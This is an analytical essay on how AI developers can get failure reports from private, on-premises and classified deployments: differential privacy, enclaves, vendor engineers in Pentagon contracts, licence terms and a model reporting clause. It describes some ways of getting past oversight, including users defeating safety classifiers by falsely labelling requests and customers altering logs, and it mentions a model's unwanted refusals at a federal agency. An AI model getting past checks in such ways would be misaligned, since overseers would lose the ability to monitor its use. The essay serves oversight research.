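Google's Urania aims to do what Clio does, but with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. It groups conversations with a differentially private method and drops groups whose size is too small after noise is added. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model describes each group using only the most common keywords, not the conversations themselves.

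Urania's privacy guarantee makes its results much less detailed. As Liu and colleagues tightened privacy, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300, and the share of topics that Urania recovered fell from 72% to 8%. Even the tightest setting had a total ε of at least 4, a much weaker guarantee than in the hospital example. Some descriptions also became too vague to use. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Urania filed the conversation under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". AI judges preferred Urania's descriptions to those of a simplified Clio 62 to 70% of the time, but when they scored the two separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

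Google nevertheless used the method in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) to study conversations in which people asked its Nano Banana model to create or edit images.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) is designed to recover some of the lost detail. Analysts first list the questions they want to answer. The program then builds categories to fit those questions and publishes a table of invented records with roughly the same statistical patterns as the real ones. Analysts can query the table as often as they like without further loss of privacy. On WildChat, the method's answers to factual questions were on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those of the best earlier method.

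A table like this can also show how two things are related, such as which tests doctors suggest for which symptoms. A developer could use one to see whether its model fails more often at some kinds of work than others. To catch categories too rare to pass the privacy threshold, SHIP has a model suggest likely ones from general knowledge. This helps find rare failures only if a model can predict them.

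### Enclaves and remote attestation

Noise protects people from whoever reads the results, but some computer still has to process the conversations. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the machine's operator cannot read it. In remote attestation, the processor signs a statement identifying the exact program in the enclave. Someone elsewhere can check the statement before sending the program any data.

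*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google combines enclaves with differential privacy. A user's phone encrypts the data and attaches a policy listing the programs that may process it. A key service running in its own enclave gives the decryption key only to those programs. It also keeps a record that stops them from using an upload more often than the policy allows. The code is open, and a public log records the approved versions, so outsiders can check what Google is able to do with the data.

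Google uses this system for Recorder, an app for its Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises speech. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains that some phones upload encrypted transcripts if their owners have agreed to help improve the app. A small Gemma model in an enclave sorts the transcripts by topic, and Google receives only noisy totals (ε = 1). A model in the enclave can also grade the summaries written by the phone's own model. Google can therefore learn how well its model works on phones, which are in effect tiny self-hosted deployments, without reading the transcripts or summaries.

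Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker and Google do not collude, and they acknowledge that an operator might infer something from side channels, such as how long a program takes or how it uses memory. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026) addresses the side-channel problem. The production system they describe used a model with only 4 billion parameters on ordinary processors, and Google was still adapting the system to graphics chips that could run larger models. A model that small can probably distinguish a reminder from a business meeting but might not recognise a missed drug interaction.

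### A design for an on-premises site

Google's system still sends encrypted conversations to Google. An army or a bank might refuse to let the text leave the building in any form, so the analysis would have to run on site. No developer is known to offer the following arrangement, but most of its parts exist.

1. The hospital and the developer agree on five things to count, such as questions about medicines and answers that missed a known interaction. The program can also answer "cannot tell", so that it does not have to invent faults.
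2. The hospital builds the analysis program from published source code and installs it in an enclave on its own server. Both sides note the program's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. Each month the program reads the hospital's logs, and a grading model inside the enclave flags suspect answers.
4. A pharmacist reads the flagged answers on site and marks the ones that were really wrong.
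5. The program adds noise to the five totals, writes them on a single page and attaches the processor's signed statement.
6. A security officer reads the page and decides whether to send it. On an air-gapped network, somebody carries it out.

The pharmacist's review matters more than the noise. Suppose that 30 of the month's 3,000 answers about medicines missed a drug interaction. If the grading model catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the good answers, it flags about 83 answers, 24 of them real failures. A pharmacist could read all 83 in an afternoon and discard the false alarms. With the noise added, the confirmed total would usually be between 17 and 31, which is enough to show that the fault is real.

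The same program could also total Claude Gov's risk scores.

Noise of this kind protects individual conversations but not the organisation, so an army would still need to report its figures in broad bands or pool them with other customers'. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes how to add up figures using cryptography and enclaves so that the organiser sees only the combined result.

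Pooling would also make rare failures easier to see. Suppose 1,000 hospitals have 60 serious failures between them. If each hospital adds its own noise with ε = 1, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about 43, which makes the 60 failures hard to detect. If the system adds noise once, to the combined total, the standard deviation is 1.4 and the failures are obvious. The developer could then warn all the hospitals, though it would not know which ones had the failures.

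### What each side must trust

The customer must trust that:

- the program does only what its published code describes, which the customer's engineers or an outside auditor can check
- the program adds enough noise, including for patients who appear in many conversations, since Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time
- the noise does not conceal data.

The last of these is hard to check, because a security officer cannot tell by looking whether 27 should have been 24. But with only five totals, the noise could hide about three characters a month.

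The developer must trust that:

- the chip maker's signature is genuine and the customer has not broken into the enclave
- the grading model and the local reviewer recognise the failures
- the logs are complete and true.

Google's enclaves protect users from Google. The hospital already holds the text and nothing leaves without approval, so its enclave mainly protects the developer, by showing that the agreed program produced the totals. This protection is harder to provide because the hospital has a motive to tamper and keeps the machine in its own building. Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that current enclaves have known weaknesses even in Google's setting.

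Attestation also cannot show that the program's input was genuine. If the hospital deleted a bad week from its logs, the program would produce a correctly signed page of wrong totals. The developer could ask the hospital to run the model server in an enclave too and have it number every exchange, so that a missing week would leave a gap. But the hospital could run the same weights on a second server that doesn't number exchanges. A customer could also invent conversations to make a harmless use look larger or a failure look rarer. Differential privacy limits how much someone who adds fake records can learn about real people, but it doesn't make the totals accurate. A hospital could also hide one accident by deleting one record, and the noise would conceal the change.

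These weaknesses matter less for ordinary faults than for misuse. A hospital has little to gain from falsifying the number of times its model misread a prescription, especially if its figures can't be singled out from a pool of 1,000.

### Safety questions that totals can answer

| Question | Could private totals answer it? |
|---|---|
| What share of requests does each kind of use make up? | Yes, almost exactly for common uses |
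| Has the model become less reliable since the last update? | Yes, if the change is large and the grading stays consistent |
| How often does a known fault occur? | Yes, if it is common at one site or many sites pool their figures |
| Has a new kind of failure appeared? | Only after it has happened many times |
| Did the model cause one serious accident? | No |
| Is the customer misusing the model? | Not reliably, because the customer controls the logs |
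| Why did the model fail? | No |

The share of use devoted to each topic may be the most valuable result, because the developer could use it to decide which hosted traffic to check. It is also the easiest to collect, since Clio and its successors are best at sorting conversations by topic.

To fix a fault, the developer needs an example as well as a total. The pharmacist who confirmed the 24 wrong answers could write a new question about an invented patient who takes the same two drugs, check that the model still misses the interaction, and send it out with the monthly page. The developer could then reproduce the fault on its own copy of the model without learning anything about the hospital's patients.

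## Vendor staff working inside sensitive deployments

Some AI developers now send staff to work inside customers' organisations, including some whose prompts the developers cannot otherwise see. Forward-deployed engineers connect a model to the customer's data and software, write its standing instructions, train users and fix what breaks. Researchers with security clearances may join them to test how the model behaves on secret work. At the military hospital, a vendor's engineer could help write the questions about invented patients, and might be the first to notice the fault.

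An engineer in the pharmacy could learn things that are not in any log. For example, staff may have stopped asking the model about children's doses because it got two of them wrong, or a technician may be pasting its answers into patients' files without checking them. The engineer might also find that the hospital's records system cuts off long medication lists before they reach the model. That would explain the missed interaction, but retraining would not fix it, and the developer could not discover it by studying its own copy of the weights.

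The hospital decides how much of the traffic an engineer can read. It may share all its logs, only the exchanges that users complain about, or only the server's settings.

### What staff may take out of a secret network

Access to classified information in the United States generally requires a security clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a work-related need to know. The information must also stay on approved systems. An engineer who sees a model misread an intelligence report therefore can't describe the report in an ordinary email to headquarters. The engineer can't tell even a colleague with the right clearance about it unless that colleague needs the information for work.

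The engineer can still discuss the fault in a secure room with colleagues who are allowed to know about it, or write an account that leaves out the secrets and ask the government to approve its release. The government might approve "The model confuses two units whose names differ by one digit", because it describes the model and not the report. An invented report that triggers the same mistake would be more useful. But the government decides what counts as secret, and it may not want outsiders to know that it uses a model for that task.

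Clearances also limit who can work on a repair. Anthropic received its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Most of the people who train a developer's models probably have no clearance, so they would have to work from the sanitised account. If the developer trained directly on the secret examples instead, the model could memorise parts of them, so the new weights would probably have to stay on the secret network and the fix would not reach anyone else.

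Banks and hospitals impose milder limits through confidentiality agreements. These might let an engineer report a fault to the developer but not reveal a client's name or copy a patient's record.

### What the 2025 Pentagon contracts let each side share

In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes for the armed forces, each worth up to $200 million. Actual spending could be far lower. According to HigherGov, a database of government contracts, OpenAI's award dates from June, and the Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million to it.

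The contracts were "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules. Poulson, writing about a separate OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command, explains that the government's public spending website does not have to list such agreements. The terms became public because the news organisation The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily blacked out. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, but the passages it quotes come from government files.

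The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reported in September 2026 that all four contracts have an "information sharing" provision. The companies could receive test datasets based on military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI. They would give the department case studies, forecasts of what future models might do, advice on its AI strategy, and information about their models' performance. Some briefings would be classified. The companies' engineers and policy experts would also join the department in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations.

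The test datasets could be the most valuable part for safety. A developer with 2,000 questions typical of an intelligence analyst's work could test every new model on them and measure how often it failed at tasks that rarely appear in hosted traffic. The provision allows the department to share such data, but nothing in the quoted passages requires it to. Those passages also don't mention reports of failures, records of prompts or figures on how the forces use each model.

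Anthropic was more explicit when it announced its contract, saying it expected to fine-tune prototypes on the department's data and to exchange "performance data, and operational feedback". The contracts themselves mention "iterative refinement" of models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Such refinement would make the models more useful to the military. It would also make them safer where it corrects wrong answers, but not necessarily where the model ought to refuse a request.

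The companies were also to forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessments would serve the public better. The Pentagon can test an engineer's report that a model misreads map coordinates, but it can't easily check forecasts of distant dangers, so her objection is strongest for those forecasts.

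### OpenAI's agreement as a feedback arrangement

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The department may use them for all lawful purposes, but *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day, lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. On 2 March, OpenAI announced extra wording against surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from companies. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use its services without a new agreement.

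Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the deal as iterative deployment. On paper, the deal has more of the parts of a feedback loop than most classified deployments do.

The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer, mainly because OpenAI wants to keep them out of autonomous weapons. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a post written from inside the company, suggests that such weapons need a model on board because an enemy can jam their communications. Keeping the models in data centres also means OpenAI has fewer places where it must run classifiers and install new versions. But "cloud" need not mean OpenAI's own servers, and classified networks are normally separate from the public internet, so an alert on one of them would not automatically reach OpenAI's headquarters.

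OpenAI says it runs the safety stack with full discretion and will not supply models without safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman told employees the government would not force a model to do a task it refused, and that OpenAI would decide which models to deploy and where. This would give OpenAI much more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov or Google reportedly has under its agreement.

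OpenAI also claims that the arrangement will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. To do this, someone at OpenAI must see what the classifiers flag, understand enough of the surrounding work to judge it, and be free to tell a person who can act. Running a classifier is not enough if the developer cannot see the results, as with Claude Gov's risk scores. To update the classifiers, OpenAI also needs to know what they have missed.

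OpenAI's security-cleared engineers will help the government use the models, and cleared safety and alignment researchers will be "in the loop" and help improve the systems over time. "In the loop" could mean anything from reading alerts every morning to joining a conference call every quarter. OpenAI does not explain what these researchers may tell colleagues who lack clearances. Its account is mostly about preventing forbidden uses, and it does not say how the people who train the next model would learn about an ordinary wrong answer.

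The department plans a working group of leaders from AI companies, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff, which might pass on some of those lessons. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the department broke the agreement. Termination would be a drastic response to a small violation, and the company would first have to discover the violation.

### Amodei's charge of "safety theater"

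In a memo to Anthropic's staff that soon leaked, Amodei called this kind of approach "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military applications. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* quotes his argument that a model cannot determine whether a person will check its work before anyone acts on it, whether the data it is analysing belongs to Americans or foreigners, or how somebody obtained the data. He also argued that a user can often get past a refusal just by lying about these things.

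Amodei was criticising a rival that had just won the business his company was losing, and he later apologised for the memo's tone (Fortune, 2026). His percentages are a guess. But his point about missing context doesn't depend on his motives, and it applies to any classifier that sees only the text of a request.

*Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* argues that a safety stack can prevent mass surveillance without being perfect, because surveillance on that scale takes so many requests. If its misses were independent, a classifier that caught only 1% of surveillance requests would have a better than 99.9% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 such requests. But if an agency describes a database of Americans' phone records as foreign, every request carries the same false description, and the classifier may miss all 1,000.

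Cleared staff could supply the context that the classifier lacks. An engineer working on site might know where the phone records came from and whether an analyst reads the model's list of suspects before passing it on. OpenAI's case is therefore stronger than Amodei's criticism of the software alone suggests, but only if the company has enough staff working where its models are used.

The volume of use makes this difficult. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, already had more than a million users in February, according to *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* (Harper, 2026). By May the department had counted tens of millions of prompts in five months, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). A total of 30 million would be about 200,000 a day. These figures are not specific to OpenAI or to classified networks, but at that volume a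 classifier that wrongly flagged one prompt in 1,000 would produce 200 false alarms a day for cleared reviewers to investigate.

The table lists the main points on which OpenAI and Amodei could be proved right or wrong.

| Question | What is public | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the full safety stack in place? | In early March, an OpenAI official said the parties were still negotiating the safeguards | A dated description of what is running |
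| Does OpenAI see the classifiers' alerts? | Only its general claim that it can verify its red lines | The contract's rules on who may read them |
| Do the classifiers catch disguised requests? | No test results | A test that includes falsely labelled data |
| Can cleared staff report what they find? | Where engineers may work, but not what they may report | The rules for taking findings off the network |

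OpenAI could publish a test of disguised requests without revealing anything about military operations. It could write 1,000 invented surveillance tasks, prepare an honest and a falsely labelled version of each, and compare how many of each its classifiers flagged. A drop from 90% to 85% would be strong evidence against Amodei's view, while a drop to 5% would largely confirm it. The number of real violations caught would be harder to interpret, because zero could mean that nobody had broken the rules or that the classifiers had missed every violation.

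### What has come out since February

Some of the safeguards were still plans when OpenAI announced them. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reported that the company would enforce its red lines partly through technical systems it "plans to build". Connie LaRossa, OpenAI's head of US national security policy, said that negotiations over the safeguards were continuing. The Decoder mentioned a three-month implementation period to settle the technical details.

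In March, The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract, so outsiders had to take the company's word for the rest. Senator Warren wrote in July that the department had given no details of its contracts with eight companies, including OpenAI, except that they allowed all lawful operational use on classified systems. She asked whether the terms OpenAI had agreed to in February still applied.

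The documents released in September confirm that the contract, through an amendment dated 27 February, provides for OpenAI to embed engineers who help government employees set up and use the system. According to The Intercept, the company can post them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, which direct American forces in a region or for a particular kind of mission. One of these, Central Command, reportedly used Claude to identify targets in the war with Iran. OpenAI's engineers could therefore work very close to decisions, such as targeting, where a model's mistakes matter most.

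The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The heading somewhat supports OpenAI's account, but it does not show who oversees whom. The Intercept found no such section in the papers for Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, so this is very weak evidence that those companies have less oversight.

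The engineers' goals may depend on another clause, which is in dispute. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a version of the contract that called for special models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that this version was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation. A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI had agreed to a version with the same number. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with OpenAI, but it had not produced the correct text when The Intercept published.

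The wording appeared under a task called "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement", which could turn observations from the field into changes to the models. The 27 February amendment has the same heading, but everything beneath it is blacked out. If the disputed aim survived in some form, staff would have good reason to record every request the model wrongly refused, but much less reason to record those it wrongly accepted.

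### Praise, refusals and one awkward question

Anthropic also used forward-deployed engineers, along with classifiers, as safeguards in its work for the Pentagon, according to Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts*. He could not tell how much of this was in the contract and how much depended on a good working relationship and Anthropic's freedom to leave.

Anthropic's 2025 contract was supposed to give it operational feedback, but the only feedback on Claude's performance it described in the California lawsuit was positive, which gave it nothing to fix.

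The channel worked when Claude refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency wanted the problem solved and had little reason to hide it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency was unhappy with Anthropic's solution or thought anyone had introduced the limits maliciously or carelessly.

An Anthropic executive, whom the court's order does not name, made a comment to a company that supplied the department with operational software. Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo against Anthropic, took the comment as questioning the use of Claude during an active military operation and listed it among his reasons for considering Anthropic a risk. It is unclear from the record whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the work, had legal or moral objections, or meant something else. Michael identified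 no attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei assured the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

The government nevertheless argued in court that the question was one reason to fear sabotage. The judge rejected this, writing that a technology vendor does not become a potential adversary "whenever it asks probing questions". A developer that cannot see its customer's prompts has to ask questions to find out whether its model suits the work. The ruling makes it harder for the government to punish a company for asking, but the department may still choose another supplier, and an engineer who wants to keep a posting might reasonably decide to say nothing.

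What vendor staff learn inside these deployments may not reach the company's executives. According to The Intercept, Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. He said he did not know.

### Detailed news from a few sites

An engineer on site could greatly improve the weakest steps in the feedback loop. In the earlier invented figures for the air-gapped hospital, the developer had a 2% chance of hearing about a noticed mistake, and then a 40% chance of finding the cause. If an engineer raised these to 30% and 70% and the other figures stayed the same, the chance that the hospital is running a fix within a year would rise from about 0.1% to 2.5%.

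Few sites would get that benefit. If the developer had engineers at 20 of 500 such sites, the average chance across all 500 would rise only to about 0.2%. The other sites could still gain from what the engineers found. If a fault affected 25 of the 500 sites and the developer chose its 20 postings at random, the chance that an engineer was working at an affected site would be about 65%. For a fault at a single site, the chance would be 4%. In practice, developers will tend to send engineers to large or prestigious customers rather than choose at random, so a combatant command is more likely to get one than a small military clinic.

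The customer also has day-to-day control over what the vendor learns through its staff. It can refuse an engineer access to the logs, delay approval to send the vendor a description of a fault, or ask the vendor to send someone else. These powers matter most when an engineer has found misuse, because the people who would have to approve the report may be the ones accused in it.

An engineer's job is to make the deployment succeed. Warren noted that when the Pentagon announced its May agreements, the only evidence of success it offered was how much its employees were using AI. An engineer judged by the same measure would work hard to fix slow answers and needless refusals, which drive users away. The engineer would have less reason to address the missed drug interaction, which doesn't affect usage, or to recommend that the customer stop using the model for prescriptions, which would reduce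 it. The problem is wider than AI models. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* warns that industry leaders are taking a larger part in testing and overseeing military technology in which they have a financial stake.

Engineers who can see what a customer is doing may still not tell the right people, as may have happened at Microsoft with Unit 8200's recordings. If engineers discuss a customer's work only with the sales team, the AI developer's safety staff could remain uninformed.

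Cleared safety researchers might do better if their pay and promotion did not depend on keeping the customer, but OpenAI has not said who its researchers report to. A cleared researcher could spend a week at the military hospital running a year of old prescriptions through the model and checking the answers with a pharmacist, then take away only invented test cases.

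## Reporting duties in model licences and contracts

A developer can't send a researcher to every site that runs its model, but it could require customers to report failures as a condition of getting the weights. Meta, Google and OpenAI do not require this for their open-weight models.

Four kinds of term are easy to confuse:

- a request to report, which a customer can ignore without breaking the agreement
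- a duty to report, which gives the developer some remedy if the customer stays silent
- a right to audit, which lets the developer, or someone acting for it, inspect the customer's records
- a duty to keep logs, without which an auditor may find nothing to inspect

### What open-weight licences ask for

Meta's Llama terms come closest to a reporting duty. Anyone who clicks "I Accept" or uses the weights agrees to Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) and, through it, to the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. Meta ends the policy by asking users to "report any violation of this Policy", along with bugs and other faults that might cause one. It lists separate addresses for reporting faults in the model, risky content, security bugs and misuse. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* contains the same request. Meta sets no deadline for reporting and no penalty for failing to report.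 It claims no right to audit and does not require anyone to keep logs.

Meta's page for reporting faults in Llama is a public one on GitHub, so if a hospital used it, anyone could read about its mistake. Llama's users must disclose known dangers of their AI systems, but only to their own end users. A hospital that discovered its system was missing drug interactions would have to warn its pharmacists but would not have to tell Meta.

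Other Llama terms may discourage reports. The policy prohibits military uses, so an army hospital that reported a missed interaction might reveal a breach. Meta also does not license Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to companies based in the European Union. A German clinic that reported a problem with one running on its own server would have to admit that it had no licence. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites government agencies to request permission for prohibited uses, which it considers case by case. Meta may learn of some uses this way, but before they have gone wrong.

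The *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover Google's older Gemma models, contain no request to report. Google reserves the right to "restrict (remotely or otherwise)" any use that it reasonably believes breaks the agreement. It could restrict a service on its own cloud, but it cannot reach a file on a disconnected machine. Anyone who passes the weights on must also include Google's use restrictions in an enforceable agreement with the recipient. Google could have passed on a reporting duty in the same way.

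Google announced in *Gemma 4* (2026) that it had switched its newest Gemma models to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and share the weights if they keep certain notices. Google presented this as freedom from "prescriptive terms of service". Apache 2.0 contains no reporting duty, and its copyright permission is irrevocable, so Google cannot later add a duty for copies it has already released. Meta chose the same licence in August for Muse Glimmer, a model designed to run locally, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

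OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the models were released under Apache 2.0 with a short usage policy. The only commitment in the *Usage Policy* is that "you agree to comply with all applicable law". A hospital running gpt-oss would therefore have to report a failure to OpenAI only if a law required it.

Some developers have made their licences stricter to protect their revenue. The French company Mistral used Apache 2.0 for Large 3 and Small 4, but then chose a modified licence with exceptions for high-revenue companies for Medium 3.5, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5*. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI made a similar change. Under the new licence condition quoted by Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially if it and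 its affiliates take in more than $20 million in a year. Other Chinese developers ask for less. Forkast notes that DeepSeek V4-Flash, downloaded 4.65 million times, uses the MIT licence, which, like Apache 2.0, is a standard licence with no duty to report.

### Why a licence duty would miss anonymous downloaders

Adding a reporting duty to these licences would change little for most downloaders. Meta's terms formally apply to anyone who uses the weights, even if they never clicked to accept them. But to enforce a reporting duty, Meta would need to know who had the model, that it had failed, and that the user had noticed. Someone who got the file from a friend has not given Meta any of this information.

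A breach of a reporting duty would also be unusually hard to detect, because the developer cannot tell from silence whether a user failed to report a problem or had none to report. A breach of a ban on spam, by contrast, may prompt complaints from the people who receive it.

Even if Meta found a breach, its remedy would be to end the licence, after which the user must delete the weights. Meta could not check that the weights had been deleted, and it would lose contact with someone who knew about the fault.

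A licence is easier to enforce against companies that the developer can identify. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, far too much for an ordinary computer, so much of its use probably goes through hosting companies. OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, listed seven providers within hours or days of the release. The largest of them may need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and that agreement would be a natural place for a duty to report. Meta has similar leverage over companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when it released Llama 4, because they must ask it for a licence.

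### Contracts with named customers

A hospital that buys an on-premises model signs a contract, so the developer at least knows who is bound by it. Vendors negotiate most of these contracts privately, and there is no public count of how many include a reporting duty.

When a contract leads customers to report problems, the reports may go to someone other than the developer. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* cover customers who get its models through another company, including some who hold the weights. When the models run on the partner's infrastructure, "any support requests must be made to the Partner". If the partner fixes the symptom without telling Mistral, Mistral may never learn about the cause.

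Government contracts are easier to inspect, though many of the relevant ones are secret. The published parts of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts do not mention reports of failures.

### Which way the duties run in GSA's draft clause

The most detailed public text is a draft clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the US government. GSA published an early version in March 2026 and a revision, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), in June. It took comments on the revision until 3 August. The clause binds nobody until GSA adopts it.

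The March version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), sets a thorough reporting duty, but it falls on the vendor. The vendor must notify the government within 72 hours of discovering a confirmed or suspected incident and send daily updates until it is resolved. Each notice must cover what happened, which data it may have affected, what the vendor has done, when it expects to finish, and how it will prevent a recurrence. The vendor must also keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident. The June version has the same notification deadline and minimum retention period.

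GSA takes its definition of an incident from a federal law on information security. It would cover a break-in but not a missed drug interaction, because in the second case the system was working normally and nobody had tampered with it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), written for companies that sell to the government, asked GSA to define AI incidents separately.

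Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that a vendor must also give seven days' notice after finding that a change has weakened a model's safeguards or made its answers less truthful. The government may run its own tests of the model but need not reveal its methods or test questions. Under the March text, the government "may" give the vendor the results.

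The table compares these terms. "Vendor" means whoever holds the contract with the government.

| Terms | Request to report | Duty to report | Right to audit or test | Duty to keep logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Users to Meta | None | None | None |
| Gemma before Gemma 4 | None | None | None | None |
| gpt-oss | None | None | None | None |
| Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer (Apache 2.0) | None | None | None | None |
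| DeepSeek V4-Flash (MIT) | None | None | None | None |
| GSA's March draft | None, but the vendor must provide channels for feedback | Vendor to government | Government may test the model | Vendor, after a security incident |

The feedback channels in GSA's March draft would let officials "report operational concerns without requiring incident classification". This is sensible for a fault like the missed interaction, because a pharmacist could report it without deciding whether it was an incident.

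However, the developer might not be able to use what the pharmacist told it. In both drafts the government owns its feedback, and the vendor may not use feedback containing government data and confidential information to improve its system. Vendors also may not use government data to train or improve a model. GSA defines government data broadly, to include prompts, answers, logs, and anonymised or derivative data. If a federal pharmacist asked the model about an invented patient to reproduce the fault, that question would be government data. A monthly page of failure totals probably would be too. Under the March draft, an official could authorise other uses in writing, but someone would have to request it.

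The government has good reasons for caution, because a model trained on its prompts might repeat parts of them to other customers, and a vendor could study them to decide what to sell next. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wants GSA to delete the feedback restriction, or at least let vendors use aggregated, de-identified feedback unless the customer opts out. Either change would suit the Coalition's members, but the opt-out would leave each agency responsible for noticing and objecting. A narrower exception for invented test cases that the agency has approved would give developers most of what they need to fix a fault.

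GSA's June draft requires logs of the system's activity that do not capture the government's actual data. Such a log could record that a pharmacist used the model at 10:40 but not the model's answer, so it would be little help in diagnosing the mistake.

Duties are also hard to impose on the developer of an open-weight model. Under the June draft, the contractor must pass certain duties on to the model's developer or obtain a statement that the developer meets them. PSC (2026), another association of government contractors, called this unworkable for open-weight developers. A contractor that has downloaded gpt-oss has no agreement with OpenAI beyond the licence. OpenAI has little reason to sign anything for a customer that pays it nothing, and the contractor has just as little reason to accept a duty to report to OpenAI.

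### Why governments can refuse a vendor's terms

GSA's draft clause takes precedence over a vendor's own terms, so it would override a duty to report in a developer's standard contract wherever the two conflicted. A conflict would be likely, because the March draft forbids vendors to move government data outside agreed premises or services without the agency's written consent, and a useful report may contain such data.

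A large government customer can also buy elsewhere. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Warren cited a press report that officials hoped these deals would push Anthropic to drop its limits on military use. A developer that insisted on incident reports could face the same pressure.

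Licences are even harder to enforce against foreign governments. Meta's terms require disputes to be heard in California courts, where the company would have trouble suing a foreign army. Meta's ban on military use did not stop Chinese military researchers from using Llama to build ChatBIT.

Developers have more bargaining power when their model is much better than the alternatives, but Anthropic still backed away from its 30-day retention rule after enterprises objected. A small clinic would probably have to accept whatever terms it was offered.

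### A model clause

GSA's draft already contains most parts of a workable reporting duty, which could be reversed so that the customer reports to the developer. A clause needs a defined trigger, a deadline, a list of required contents, a recipient permitted to receive the report, a requirement to preserve evidence, a way to check compliance, and a remedy. The following version is for an on-premises contract with a bank, hospital or agency.

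1. The Customer shall report every Model Incident it learns of. A Model Incident is an event in which the Model's answer or action caused injury, unauthorised access to a computer system or a loss above $50,000, or would probably have done so if nobody had stepped in. One report may cover repeated incidents with the same apparent cause.
2. The Customer shall send a first notice within 72 hours of learning of the incident and a full report within 30 days.
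3. The full report shall state the Model's version, any fine-tuning, the tools connected to it, what happened and how often. It shall include an example that reproduces the failure, using invented data if the original is confidential.
4. The Customer shall send reports to the Developer's named safety contact, who shall hold any clearance the Customer requires. A reseller that receives a report shall forward it within two working days. The Developer may use reports only to test and correct its models and to warn other customers, without naming the Customer.
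5. The Customer shall keep prompts, answers and records of the Model's actions on its premises for one year.
6. Each year an independent reviewer, acceptable to both parties, may examine a random sample of these records on site. The reviewer shall tell the Developer only how many unreported Model Incidents the sample contained and whether staff had known of them.
7. A Customer that knowingly fails to report shall pay the Developer $[amount]. The Developer shall credit the Customer $[amount] for each full report whose example reproduces the failure, and shall not end the contract because of a report.

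Under this clause, a dangerous omission would still be reportable if a pharmacist caught it before the patient took the drugs. The clause also groups repeats of the same fault, so if staff confirmed 24 missed interactions in a month, the hospital would send one report with a count instead of 24 notices.

Seventy-two hours is short for a classified site, where officials must approve anything that leaves. The first notice could therefore be a single line giving the model's version and the kind of harm. The clause does not override secrecy law, so an agency might still withhold the example.

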